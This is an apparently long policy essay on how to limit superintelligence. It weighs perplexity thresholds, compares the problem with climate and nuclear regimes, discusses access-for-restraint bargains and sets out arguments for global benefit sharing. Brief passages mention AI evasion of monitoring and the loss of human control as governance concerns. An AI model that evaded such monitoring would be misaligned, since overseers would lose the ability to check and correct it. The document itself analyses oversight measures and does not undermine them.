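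The signatories named no body to certify a scientific consensus and no vote or poll to measure buy-in. They also did not say whether the buy-in of Americans would be enough for a model that endangers Kenyans. A ban on superintelligence requires someone to judge before training whether a model will be superintelligent, because a company that tests a model only after training it may already have broken the ban.

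If Bostrom is right that researchers learn fastest once they can study the actual system, the ban would also hold back the evidence needed to lift it. Supporters can answer that researchers still have plenty to learn from weaker models, and that if building a superintelligence is the only way to find out whether it is safe, that is a good reason not to build one. I see nothing in the statement that resolves this dilemma, but many of the signatories want a ban that is hard to lift.

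### Perplexity as a measuring stick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, a numerical measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They then test it on text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

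log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options, and a log-perplexity of about 1.39. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on its own source code and published the results. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that solved long-open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose only from about 37% to 47%, while the models advanced from fluent chat to original mathematics.

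Pachocki favors perplexity as the measure because models soon master any particular test, while perplexity has remained the same yardstick for years. He expects further important abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know which, and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for them. Developers would therefore agree on a limit and not pass it until they reached a named milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, then move to the next limit. One such milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

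Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as a measure. When programmers find a more efficient way to train, perplexity falls even if the number of operations does not, so a perplexity limit would not become outdated in the same way as a compute limit. A researcher at METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, made this point in a discussion collected in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

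Its main weakness is that it covers only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and teaches it to reason through problems, and perplexity does not register the improvement. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on behalf of Anthropic with this objection. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, gives the figures for four OpenAI models alongside their scores on an index of overall ability:

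| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. More generally, Mowshowitz notes that perplexity changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so anyone tracking only perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time.

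Kaplan also objected that developers can shift the score by changing how they train a model or format the test, and that a cap on perplexity would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to gain ability. Kaplan added that scores are hard to compare between companies because each measures its models on its own code. Kaplan still published Anthropic's curve as a guide to the company's rate of progress, and wants to combine several measures, including how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

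It is uncertain how a model's score for predicting text relates to the danger it poses. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Climate scientists can estimate what another tenth of a degree of warming will do to reefs and harvests, but nobody can yet estimate the effects of another hundredth of a point of log-perplexity.

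### What OpenAI's proposal leaves open

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman built on it with a broader proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They gave human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

OpenAI proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people themselves become more capable. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI would limit even a well-behaved system because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The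 first threshold would depend on whether developers can still monitor what their models do.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to a company that did not. They also gave no timetable and no role to governments. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes is right about the proposal as it stands, because a limit that moves only when developers prove something needs someone else to judge the proof, and nobody has that job yet. The criticism is too harsh on the idea itself, since such a limit can be strict if someone does.

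Perplexity also fits the first principle badly. It measures how well a model predicts a body of text, and language models have long been better than people at predicting the next token. A perplexity score therefore does not measure how far a model exceeds human ability at research, persuasion or anything else that matters for control.

OpenAI argues that without shared limits, a cautious company loses ground to its rivals. It said that its own pause in September 2026 had hurt its competitive position. This is a reasonable argument for a common rule, but it is also a reason to doubt that a voluntary one would last. On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive took a different approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing principles for legislation and announcing that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks to make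 them safer.

Altman and Brockman left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI had taken a similar position in 2023, when *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should democratically set the bounds for AI. The company admitted then that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this, and the limits it proposed three years later still did not include one.

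### How far the comparison with climate holds

The 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* compares the two problems in detail. In both, many different harms come through a single channel, greenhouse gases in one case and AI capability in the other, which makes a single limit attractive.

The comparison is weakest on measurement. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) puts the change in this year's fossil emissions between a fall of 1.5% and a rise of 0.6%, a range of about 0.8 billion tonnes in a total of 38 billion. Independent scientists can check those figures, but outsiders cannot check a perplexity score that a company measures on its private code. Better access for inspectors could fix that, but it would not show them how much danger a given score represents.

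Climate harm is mostly gradual. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that each tenth of a degree makes things somewhat worse, and that 1.5°C and 2°C are targets to rally around rather than physical thresholds. Many harms from AI, including fraud and job losses, may grow in the same way. Loss of human control is different because there may be a point after which people cannot regain it, and nobody knows where that point is. A slightly wrong limit does little damage when harm is gradual but could be fatal in this case, so a sensible limit would have to leave a wide margin.

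The same difference affects what happens after a failure. The world's average temperature in 2024 was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, although a single year does not break the Paris goal, which concerns the long-term average. Governments can still limit the overshoot and might eventually reverse some of it. Reversing it would be slow, because new carbon-removal technologies currently remove less carbon dioxide in a year than fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes. But an AI limit meant to prevent extinction has to work the first time, because no one would be left to try again.

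An AI capability threshold would also have to be agreed much sooner. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, the usual interval between climate summits, so a process that took 23 years to agree on a number would be too slow to be useful.

A limit on AI should be easier to agree on than a temperature target in one respect, because it involves fewer actors. Almost everyone on Earth burns fuel or buys things from people who do, while only a few companies in a few countries can train frontier models, the most capable at a given time. A limit could start with an agreement among those companies. But a single developer that ignored it could cause a catastrophe, whereas a small country that ignores its climate target barely changes the temperature. And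 as training becomes more efficient, more developers will be able to reach any fixed level of ability.

The last difference is that the benefits may be harder to separate from the harms with AI than with fossil fuels. Solar panels and electric cars can supply the electricity and transport people want without most of the harm from carbon dioxide. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, and as they became cheaper, limiting emissions required less sacrifice. With AI, the same ability may be used to design a medicine or a weapon. According to the 2023 essay, safe AI is unlikely ever to be economically superior to unsafe AI in the way that solar power can be superior to coal.

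The benefits and risks of AI can be partly separated. Amodei argues that the size of the risks depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models. A system built only to predict protein shapes offers medical benefits with little danger of taking control. A limit on general ability would still mean giving up some benefits while it lasted. The essay calls the dollar cost of AI safety trivial next to the trillions needed to rebuild the world's energy system. That may be true of research and testing, but it leaves out the cures and economic growth that a limit would delay.

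### What climate policy can still teach

The climate record still offers lessons, one of which is that a somewhat arbitrary number can be useful. Nothing special happens at 1.5°C, but the figure gave scientists something to calculate, and in July 2025 the International Court of Justice treated it as the primary temperature goal that governments had agreed on. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before. Cheap clean energy explains much of this slowdown, so it is weak evidence that targets work, but it does count against the idea that a target is worthless without an enforcer.

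Climate policy also shows that governments can act before the science is settled. In the 1992 climate convention, they accepted that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that this precautionary principle is now a general principle of international law. They say that, together with the human right to life, it already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

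They acknowledge that lawyers dispute the principle's exact content, and no court has applied it to AI in this way. The principle is useful for answering those who want to wait for proof of danger, but it gives little help in deciding where to set a limit, such as whether to choose a log-perplexity of 0.75 or 0.70. Delay can also cause irreversible harm because, as Bostrom argues, people die while they wait for better medicine.

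*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that carbon pricing, though elegant, proved hard to enact, and that most progress came from a mixture of standards, subsidies and research grants. Technical progress also made some laws possible. Governments could not have required electric cars in the 1970s, just as they cannot now require AI safeguards that nobody has invented. The people who wrote good climate laws often came from organisations that had spent years building expertise and contacts, so the essay recommends creating such organisations for AI before anyone knows which rules they will propose.

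This advice assumes there is time. The essay predicted that the most serious risks would come only in the middle and long run, which was easier to believe in 2023 than after the mathematical results of 2026. Standing institutions may still be worth building if time is short, because governments that have to agree on a limit within months will need experts, tests and negotiating channels already in place.

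Burden sharing is the part of climate policy least reflected in AI limits. Altman and Brockman worried about fairness between cautious and reckless companies, but proposed nothing for countries that have no such companies. In climate policy, those countries ask for help with the cost of using less fossil fuel. A cap on superintelligence would require little of them directly, since they were not going to build it. But they stand to lose a share of what it might have produced, and could reasonably ask in return for access to the AI that the limit still allows.

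## Trading access to benefits for restraint

Governments have tried to trade access for restraint before, in bargains over nuclear technology, chemicals that destroy ozone, minerals on the deep seabed and samples of dangerous viruses.

### The terms of a bargain

The holders of a technology offer something that other countries want, such as reactor fuel, money for replacement chemicals or a supply of vaccines. In return, those countries usually give up the right to build or use a dangerous version of the technology. Both sides need a way to check that everyone is keeping their promises and a penalty for breaking them. The penalty is often losing the access that persuaded countries to join.

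A state has reason to join if

A + S > V

where A is the value of the access it gets by joining, S is the safety it gains by joining, and V is the value of what it could do on its own. S includes only the safety that depends on the state's own decision. If other countries would restrain themselves anyway, a state that stays out enjoys the benefit of their restraint for free.

The numbers in this table are invented.

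| State | A | S | V | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state with no AI industry | 5 | 1 | 2 | Yes (6 > 2) |
| State near the frontier | 10 | 30 | 100 | No (40 < 100) |
| The same state, if its main rival will stop only if it does | 10 | 95 | 100 | Yes (105 > 100) |
| The same state, if members refuse to sell it chips | 10 | 30 | 35 | Yes (40 > 35) |

A state that joins may still cheat. Suppose the small state could gain an extra 3 by secretly breaking the rules, but would lose its access, worth 5, if inspectors found out. It would expect to gain from cheating unless the inspectors had at least a 60% chance of catching it (3 ÷ 5). This assumes that the holders can still withdraw access when they discover the breach, and that the breach has not already caused a disaster.

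### Nuclear technology

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and license harmless uses. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working. Under the plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for a country that broke the rules.

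The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and refused to give up its veto. Neither government would act first, and the Soviet government had good reason to want a bomb while only the United States had them. The plan failed in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

President Eisenhower asked for much less in his Atoms for Peace speech of 1953. He proposed that governments contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, spreads the peaceful use of nuclear energy and tries to ensure that nobody uses its help for military purposes. These tasks conflict when the same equipment has both peaceful and military uses. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use, the United States supplied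 heavy water to run it, and India used the reactor's plutonium in the nuclear device it exploded in 1974.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, turned the exchange into a general bargain. Four of its articles contain the main terms:

- **Article II:** countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them.
- **Article III:** those countries accept IAEA safeguards, which are inspections and accounts of nuclear material.
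- **Article IV:** all members have a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those that can help others to develop it promise to do so.
- **Article VI:** all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.

The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea is the only country to have joined without nuclear weapons and later tested one, after announcing its withdrawal in 2003. American security guarantees also contributed to this record by persuading allies such as Japan and West Germany that they could do without a bomb.

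Members have received more modest benefits under Article IV. About 30 countries generate nuclear electricity. The IAEA also helps about 150 countries with projects such as cancer treatment and pest control, but the fund for this work depends on voluntary contributions, and its target in the early 2020s was only about €90 million a year.

At first, inspectors mainly visited sites that governments had declared, which left a serious gap. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, and more than 140 countries have brought it into force. The penalty for breach is still weak, and a member can leave with three months' notice and keep much of what it learned as a member.

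The nuclear powers' promise to pursue disarmament is the vaguest part of the bargain, because Article VI sets no date or number for cuts. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through cuts by Washington and Moscow, but New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, has expired.

Members review the treaty every five years, and on 22 May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that a major obstacle was a line stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The US delegation insisted on keeping the line, but Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA's board had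 earlier found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Each side could accuse the other of breaking the bargain, and other governments may now doubt that accepting inspectors will protect their facilities from attack.

The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. One deleted passage stated that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle them to keep their weapons indefinitely. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames their resistance, along with the Iran war, for the lack of progress. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told them it was wrong to assume that other countries would keep their promises if the nuclear powers neglected their own.

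Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, judges that members still strongly support the treaty in words but have done little to follow through. The treaty's legal obligations remain in force, and most countries without nuclear weapons have complied through decades of disappointment over disarmament under Article VI. They probably do so because they value their neighbours' restraint more than access to reactors or the promise of disarmament. If so, the greatest danger to the treaty would be a neighbour acquiring nuclear weapons.

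### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has been much more successful. Governments agreed to cut, and later to end, production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals. These chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got a ten-year grace period before the cuts applied to them.

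China and India initially stayed out, partly because they would have had to pay for substitutes that Western companies had developed. In 1990 rich countries agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Members of the protocol also stopped trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, so those countries lost suppliers and customers. This trade ban gave countries another reason to join, besides the fund. A member that misses its targets usually gets help and a timetable first, but it can also lose its privileges under the protocol.

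Every UN member state has joined the protocol. The fund has approved more than $4 billion in spending, and donors agreed on a further $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol controls. In 2022 scientists projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

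The protocol has also survived a major breach. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, even though countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities then cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell. Scientists could detect this breach by measuring the air, without inspecting factories, but a secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the air.

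Restraint was also cheap. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting these chemicals would bring the United States more than $1.3 trillion in benefits at a cost of about $21 billion, even if no other country took part, so the United States did not need to be paid to join. A few companies made most of the chemicals and expected to sell the replacements. The fund was therefore needed only to persuade poorer countries to make a fairly inexpensive change. An AI fund would have a harder task, because there is no such substitute for the most capable models.

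### The deep seabed

The seabed bargain concerned wealth that nobody had yet extracted. Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered in lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt and other metals. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind". Under this principle no country may claim that area, and everyone should benefit from its minerals, especially people in developing countries.

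The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set detailed terms for sharing the benefits of seabed mining. A company applying to an International Seabed Authority would have to identify two sites of equal estimated value. The company could mine one, and the Authority would reserve the other for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Private miners would have to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms, and governments would help to finance its first mine.

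The United States refused to sign, and most other industrialised countries stayed out. By the early 1990s the convention was about to come into force without most of the countries whose companies could mine the seabed. Governments rewrote the terms in 1994, ending compulsory technology transfer, production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise. They also gave industrialised countries enough votes on the Authority's council to block decisions. Most of those countries then joined, but the United States did not.

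So far the common heritage principle has produced almost no wealth to share. By 2025 the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts, but no company had begun commercial mining. Some of the reserved sites have gone to companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga but owned by a Canadian firm. In April 2025 the US president ordered officials to speed up permits under American law that would let companies mine beyond national waters without going through the Authority.

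The original terms asked industrialised countries to give away technology and money for something they thought they could obtain alone. Joining gave their companies an internationally recognised claim to a site, which helps a mining company borrow money, but the countries gained little safety from others' restraint. They could therefore demand better terms. A promise to share AI's future wealth could be cut back in the same way unless the recipients still have something AI's owners need when payment is due.

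### Virus samples and vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus, because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines too expensive for Indonesians. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) responded in 2011 with a framework for pandemic influenza. Under it, companies that benefit from the shared samples together contribute $28 million a year, and vaccine makers sign contracts promising WHO some of their output in a pandemic.

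The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 would extend this exchange to other dangerous pathogens. Under Article 12 (WHO, 2025), countries would share samples and genetic sequences quickly and receive the resulting benefits "on an equal footing". In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as it produces them. It would donate at least 10% of its output and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices. If participating companies made a billion doses, WHO would get about 200 million, at least half of them free. The poorer half of the world's countries contain about half of its people, so they could still wait a long time for enough doses.

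The agreement offers much less help to countries that want to make vaccines themselves. According to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), technology transfer was the last point in dispute after more than 24 hours of continuous negotiation. Some governments wanted transfer to be strictly voluntary, while others wanted stronger obligations. The final text promotes transfer "as mutually agreed", which WHO (2025) defines as "willingly undertaken". As with the seabed, developing countries did not get compulsory transfer.

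The agreement has not yet delivered any vaccines. Governments left the rules for exchanging samples and benefits to an annex. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* explains that they can sign the agreement only after adopting the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it comes into force. Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex, and the assembly gave them another year.

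Countries disagree mainly about when a user of a sample should take on binding obligations. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that more than 80 states, many of them African, proposed standard contracts that would link access to enforceable obligations from the start. The European Union and other industrialised countries replied that binding every researcher so early could slow science and encourage people to avoid the system. The African states also want countries to keep control of their samples and raw data, while the European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules.

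In November 2026 the negotiators again committed to finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). In News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), Brazil's ambassador reports considerable progress on both access and benefits. But the United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, withdrew from the negotiations in January 2025.

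Countries that supply samples may also have little leverage. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, points out that companies can often get a pathogen from another source, so a country may not be able to stop them by withholding its sample. Proving which sample a company used is also difficult. Love would instead attach the obligation to share benefits to the approval and sale of pandemic products, where governments have power over manufacturers. This gives governments more leverage, but those with the most valuable markets are mostly in rich countries, which have less to gain from using it.

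Article 12 requires all parts of the exchange to begin at the same time, so neither side has to hand over its share first and hope that the other will follow. This deals well with the problem that defeated Baruch.

### What AI developers could offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) finds three main motives for sharing AI's benefits between countries: speeding up growth in poorer countries, helping those countries shape their own technology, and advancing foreign policy goals. Governments with foreign policy goals could give access on the condition that recipients follow safety rules.

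Cullen O'Keefe proposed such a bargain in *Chips for Peace* (2024), whose title echoes Eisenhower's speech. The United States and its allies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips, and O'Keefe proposes that they form a coalition whose members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to countries that refuse the rules. Shared benefits would raise A, and restrictions on chips would lower V. Scholefield and colleagues describe a related proposal in which a state could get safety certification only if it restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states. Both proposals resemble the Montreal Protocol's combination of a fund and a trade ban.

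The kind of benefit the coalition shares matters as much as the amount. Some benefits are easy to withdraw if the recipient breaks the agreement, while others could help it become a dangerous AI developer.

| Benefit | Can the provider withdraw it? | Does it spread danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes, by stopping payments | Little, unless the recipient spends it on risky AI |
| Use of a model on the provider's computers | Yes, immediately | Some, through misuse that the provider can monitor |
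| Computing power | Yes if rented, hardly if the chips are delivered | More, because the same chips may run or train models |
| The ability to build models | No | Most, because it creates new developers |

Dennis and colleagues group computing power with data, training methods and skilled staff as development resources. Computing power is worth treating separately because a provider can rent out computers and monitor their use, but cannot take back a training method once engineers have learned it. Open-weight models are also an exception to the second row, since the provider can neither withdraw nor monitor them.

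Money and monitored access are therefore the safest things to offer, and they would be enough for a government that mainly wants better hospitals or faster growth. But a government that wants to stop depending on foreign companies needs chips and expertise, which are the benefits most likely to spread dangerous capabilities. Canada and the United States faced the same problem with nuclear aid to India, because the help that made Indian scientists more independent also brought them closer to a bomb.

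A shared institution might give countries influence without giving each of them the technology. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty organisation that develops advanced AI, distributes the benefits among its members and lets countries outside the race influence its direction. The organisation would recruit internationally but screen researchers for security. The Frontier AI Collaborative, described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), could buy or build systems for people whom commercial developers neglect. Either body would still have to decide whom to trust with its most dangerous work, and countries whose researchers failed the screening might doubt that they were full partners.

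Dennis and colleagues also list reasons why benefit sharing might fail. Markets may spread AI widely on their own, since people in most countries can already use the leading chatbots. In that case a promise of access adds little to A, and only a threat to cut off existing access would give the coalition much leverage. Powerful countries could also use that threat to extract concessions unrelated to safety. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a World Internet Conference paper to which Chinese institutions contributed heavily, describes export controls and "technological blockades" as part of a zero-sum mindset that leaves less room for cooperation. Countries that see chip restrictions this way would probably treat O'Keefe's coalition as a rival bloc.

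Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk measures such as digital infrastructure and AI applications for development. These are worthwhile in themselves, but donors who attach no conditions don't get restraint in return.

Most poor countries would not train a frontier model anyway, so they have little restraint to offer. Their cooperation would become more valuable if a company tried to escape a limit by moving its data centre abroad, or if training became cheap enough for many more countries to attempt. But if access depends only on bargaining power, the poorest people may receive the least. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology, whatever they can offer in return.

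### States near the frontier

Access to shared benefits is least attractive to the countries whose restraint matters most. The United States and China can build their own frontier models, so neither needs to accept a limit to obtain what the other could share. A deal could still offer each of them S, the added safety from a rival's restraint.

A government's estimate of the danger is likely to affect its decision far more than any plausible offer of benefits. In the invented example, the frontier state had A = 10 and V = 100, so it will join only if the agreement gives it more than 90 in added safety. If it would lose 1,000 in an AI disaster, the agreement must reduce the chance of disaster by more than nine percentage points. Doubling the value of access from 10 to 20 lowers this requirement only to eight points. If the state would instead lose 10,000, a reduction of less than one point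 is enough.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reach a similar priority from a much more pessimistic starting point. They think AI development on its current course is likely to end in catastrophe, and want governments to build the means to monitor and halt it. If they are right, continuing to race is a bad choice even for the leading country. To stop, its government would mainly need to be convinced of the danger and confident that others will stop too. They mention benefit sharing as something that might help countries move from threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects to a verified agreement. Nuclear arms control was roughly similar, in that Washington and Moscow each accepted limits to get limits on the other.

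Benefit sharing could still reassure a frontier state that it won't lose its share of the gains if it stops development and another country later resumes it. But this promise is hard to make credible, because a country that builds superintelligence first might become so powerful that nobody could force it to share. Recipients would therefore prefer benefits they can hold from the start, such as chips on their own territory, to a promise of future payments. Giving recipients this security leaves the provider less protected, because it cannot easily take the chips back if the recipient breaks the agreement.

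Trading access for restraint is more promising with countries whose companies are pursuing frontier AI but trail the leaders. Early in 2025 Dennis and colleagues named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as examples. These countries have programmes to give up, so the leading countries have a reason to offer them access in return. They also depend on foreign chips, and guaranteed use of the best models might be worth more to them than expensive models of their own that remain a generation behind. They would have less reason to accept if the leading countries kept racing, because they would be giving up their own programmes while the main danger remained.

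## Why everyone might be owed a share

Bargaining may leave the poorest people with nothing unless they have a claim to some of the gains regardless of their bargaining power. Bostrom and colleagues base such a claim on the unusual circumstances that superintelligence would create. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who work at Google DeepMind but speak only for themselves, base it on moral principles that apply to any transformative technology.

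### The vector field method

People disagree about how much equality matters. Bostrom and colleagues leave that disagreement open and ask how superintelligence should change each person's view, whatever it was before. If someone now gives an aim a weight of X, the special circumstances of superintelligence, Y, should lead them to give it a weight of f_Y(X).

The name comes from mathematics, where a vector field puts an arrow at every point in a space, like a weather map showing the wind in each place. Here the points are political positions, and each arrow shows which way people who hold that position should move. Suppose a libertarian gives economic equality a weight of 1 out of 10 and a socialist gives it 7. If f_Y(X) = X + 2, they move to 3 and 9. They disagree as much as before, but both now want more redistribution. The function can also change what an aim means, for example if some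 kinds of inequality stop mattering and others become more important. If every position needed its own unrelated answer, f would be "nothing more than a lookup table" and the method would be useless.

If an argument doubles the weight a person gives to a consideration, it has no effect on someone who gives that consideration no weight. An argument for sharing therefore has to appeal to something its audience already cares about.

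Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting aims desiderata, meaning features that a good policy should have. Some concern digital minds and the process of making decisions, including doubts about whether political participation will keep its value. The rest concern the size of the gains (efficiency) and their division (allocation):

| Heading | Desideratum | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence arrives eventually, and its benefits arrive soon |
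| Efficiency | AI safety | Developers can make AI behave as intended without excessive cost or delay, and they proceed with caution |
| Efficiency | Conditional stabilisation | If only drastic measures can prevent a global catastrophe, someone takes them in time |
| Efficiency | Non-turbulence | Political systems stay orderly and adapt to rapid change |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | Everyone exposed to the risk gets a share of the gains |
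| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity | Society satisfies many values that would cost only a tiny part of its resources |
| Allocation | Continuity | Wealth and power do not concentrate or change hands more than necessary |

These aims can conflict. Conditional stabilisation might require worldwide surveillance or a single authority able to overrule everyone else, which would be an extreme concentration of power. The method gives the direction of each policy change but not its size, so it can't be used to decide how much concentration of power to accept for a given gain in safety.

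*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* may also overstate how far people's views will shift in the same direction. In the discussion under *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, an online summary, one reader objects that facts may affect a person who cares about material consumption differently from one who cares about dignity and relationships. The summary's author expects the allocation arguments to apply to any technological revolution. That is largely right about the arguments from wealth and upheaval, but not about the argument from shared risk, since steam engines did not threaten to kill everyone.

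### Risk, insurance and upheaval

The argument from risk is that if superintelligence might kill everyone, a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI bears that risk along with its developers, so fairness requires that she also get some of the benefit if things go well. Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them. Such compensation matters most when nobody could compensate the victims afterwards, because they would be dead or the culprit bankrupt. Bostrom and colleagues add that charging innovators for the dangers they create, while ignoring the benefits they create for others, could discourage useful experiments.

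This argument can persuade only people who care about fairness and think the danger is real. A company that puts the chance of extinction at one in a billion could accept the principle and conclude that it owes the girl almost nothing.

The insurance argument for sharing rests on self-interest instead. Nobody knows who will build superintelligence, and an extra dollar is worth less to the rich than to the poor. Suppose two countries, each with wealth of 100, have an equal chance of winning gains of 10,000, and each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. Each would then value the gamble as much as having a guaranteed wealth of √(10,100 × 100) ≈ 1,005. If they agree that the winner will give the loser a fifth of the gains, this rises to √(8,100 × 2,100) ≈ 4,124, so even a selfish government should sign such an agreement.

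But a country has to sign early, because in this example it stops wanting the deal once its chance of winning passes about 93%. A country with no chance of winning also has nothing to put into the pool, so the contenders have no selfish reason to include it. Bostrom and colleagues borrow the term "veil of ignorance" from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they would be. In reality, people know much more about their position. Everyone can already see that a village in Azerbaijan is unlikely to own the first superintelligence, so insurance protects rivals from each other better than it protects the girl.

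They apply similar reasoning to power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Guaranteed rights would suit nearly all of these people, including those who expect to do well.

The case for continuity is based on two kinds of upheaval that AI could cause. The first is concentration of wealth and power. AI might replace workers, so that money once paid in wages goes to the owners of capital, or the first developer might gain an unbeatable lead. Automated surveillance could also let rulers stay in power without public support and keep more of the country's output for themselves. The second is permutation, in which wealth and power change hands so that people's current rank no longer predicts their future rank.

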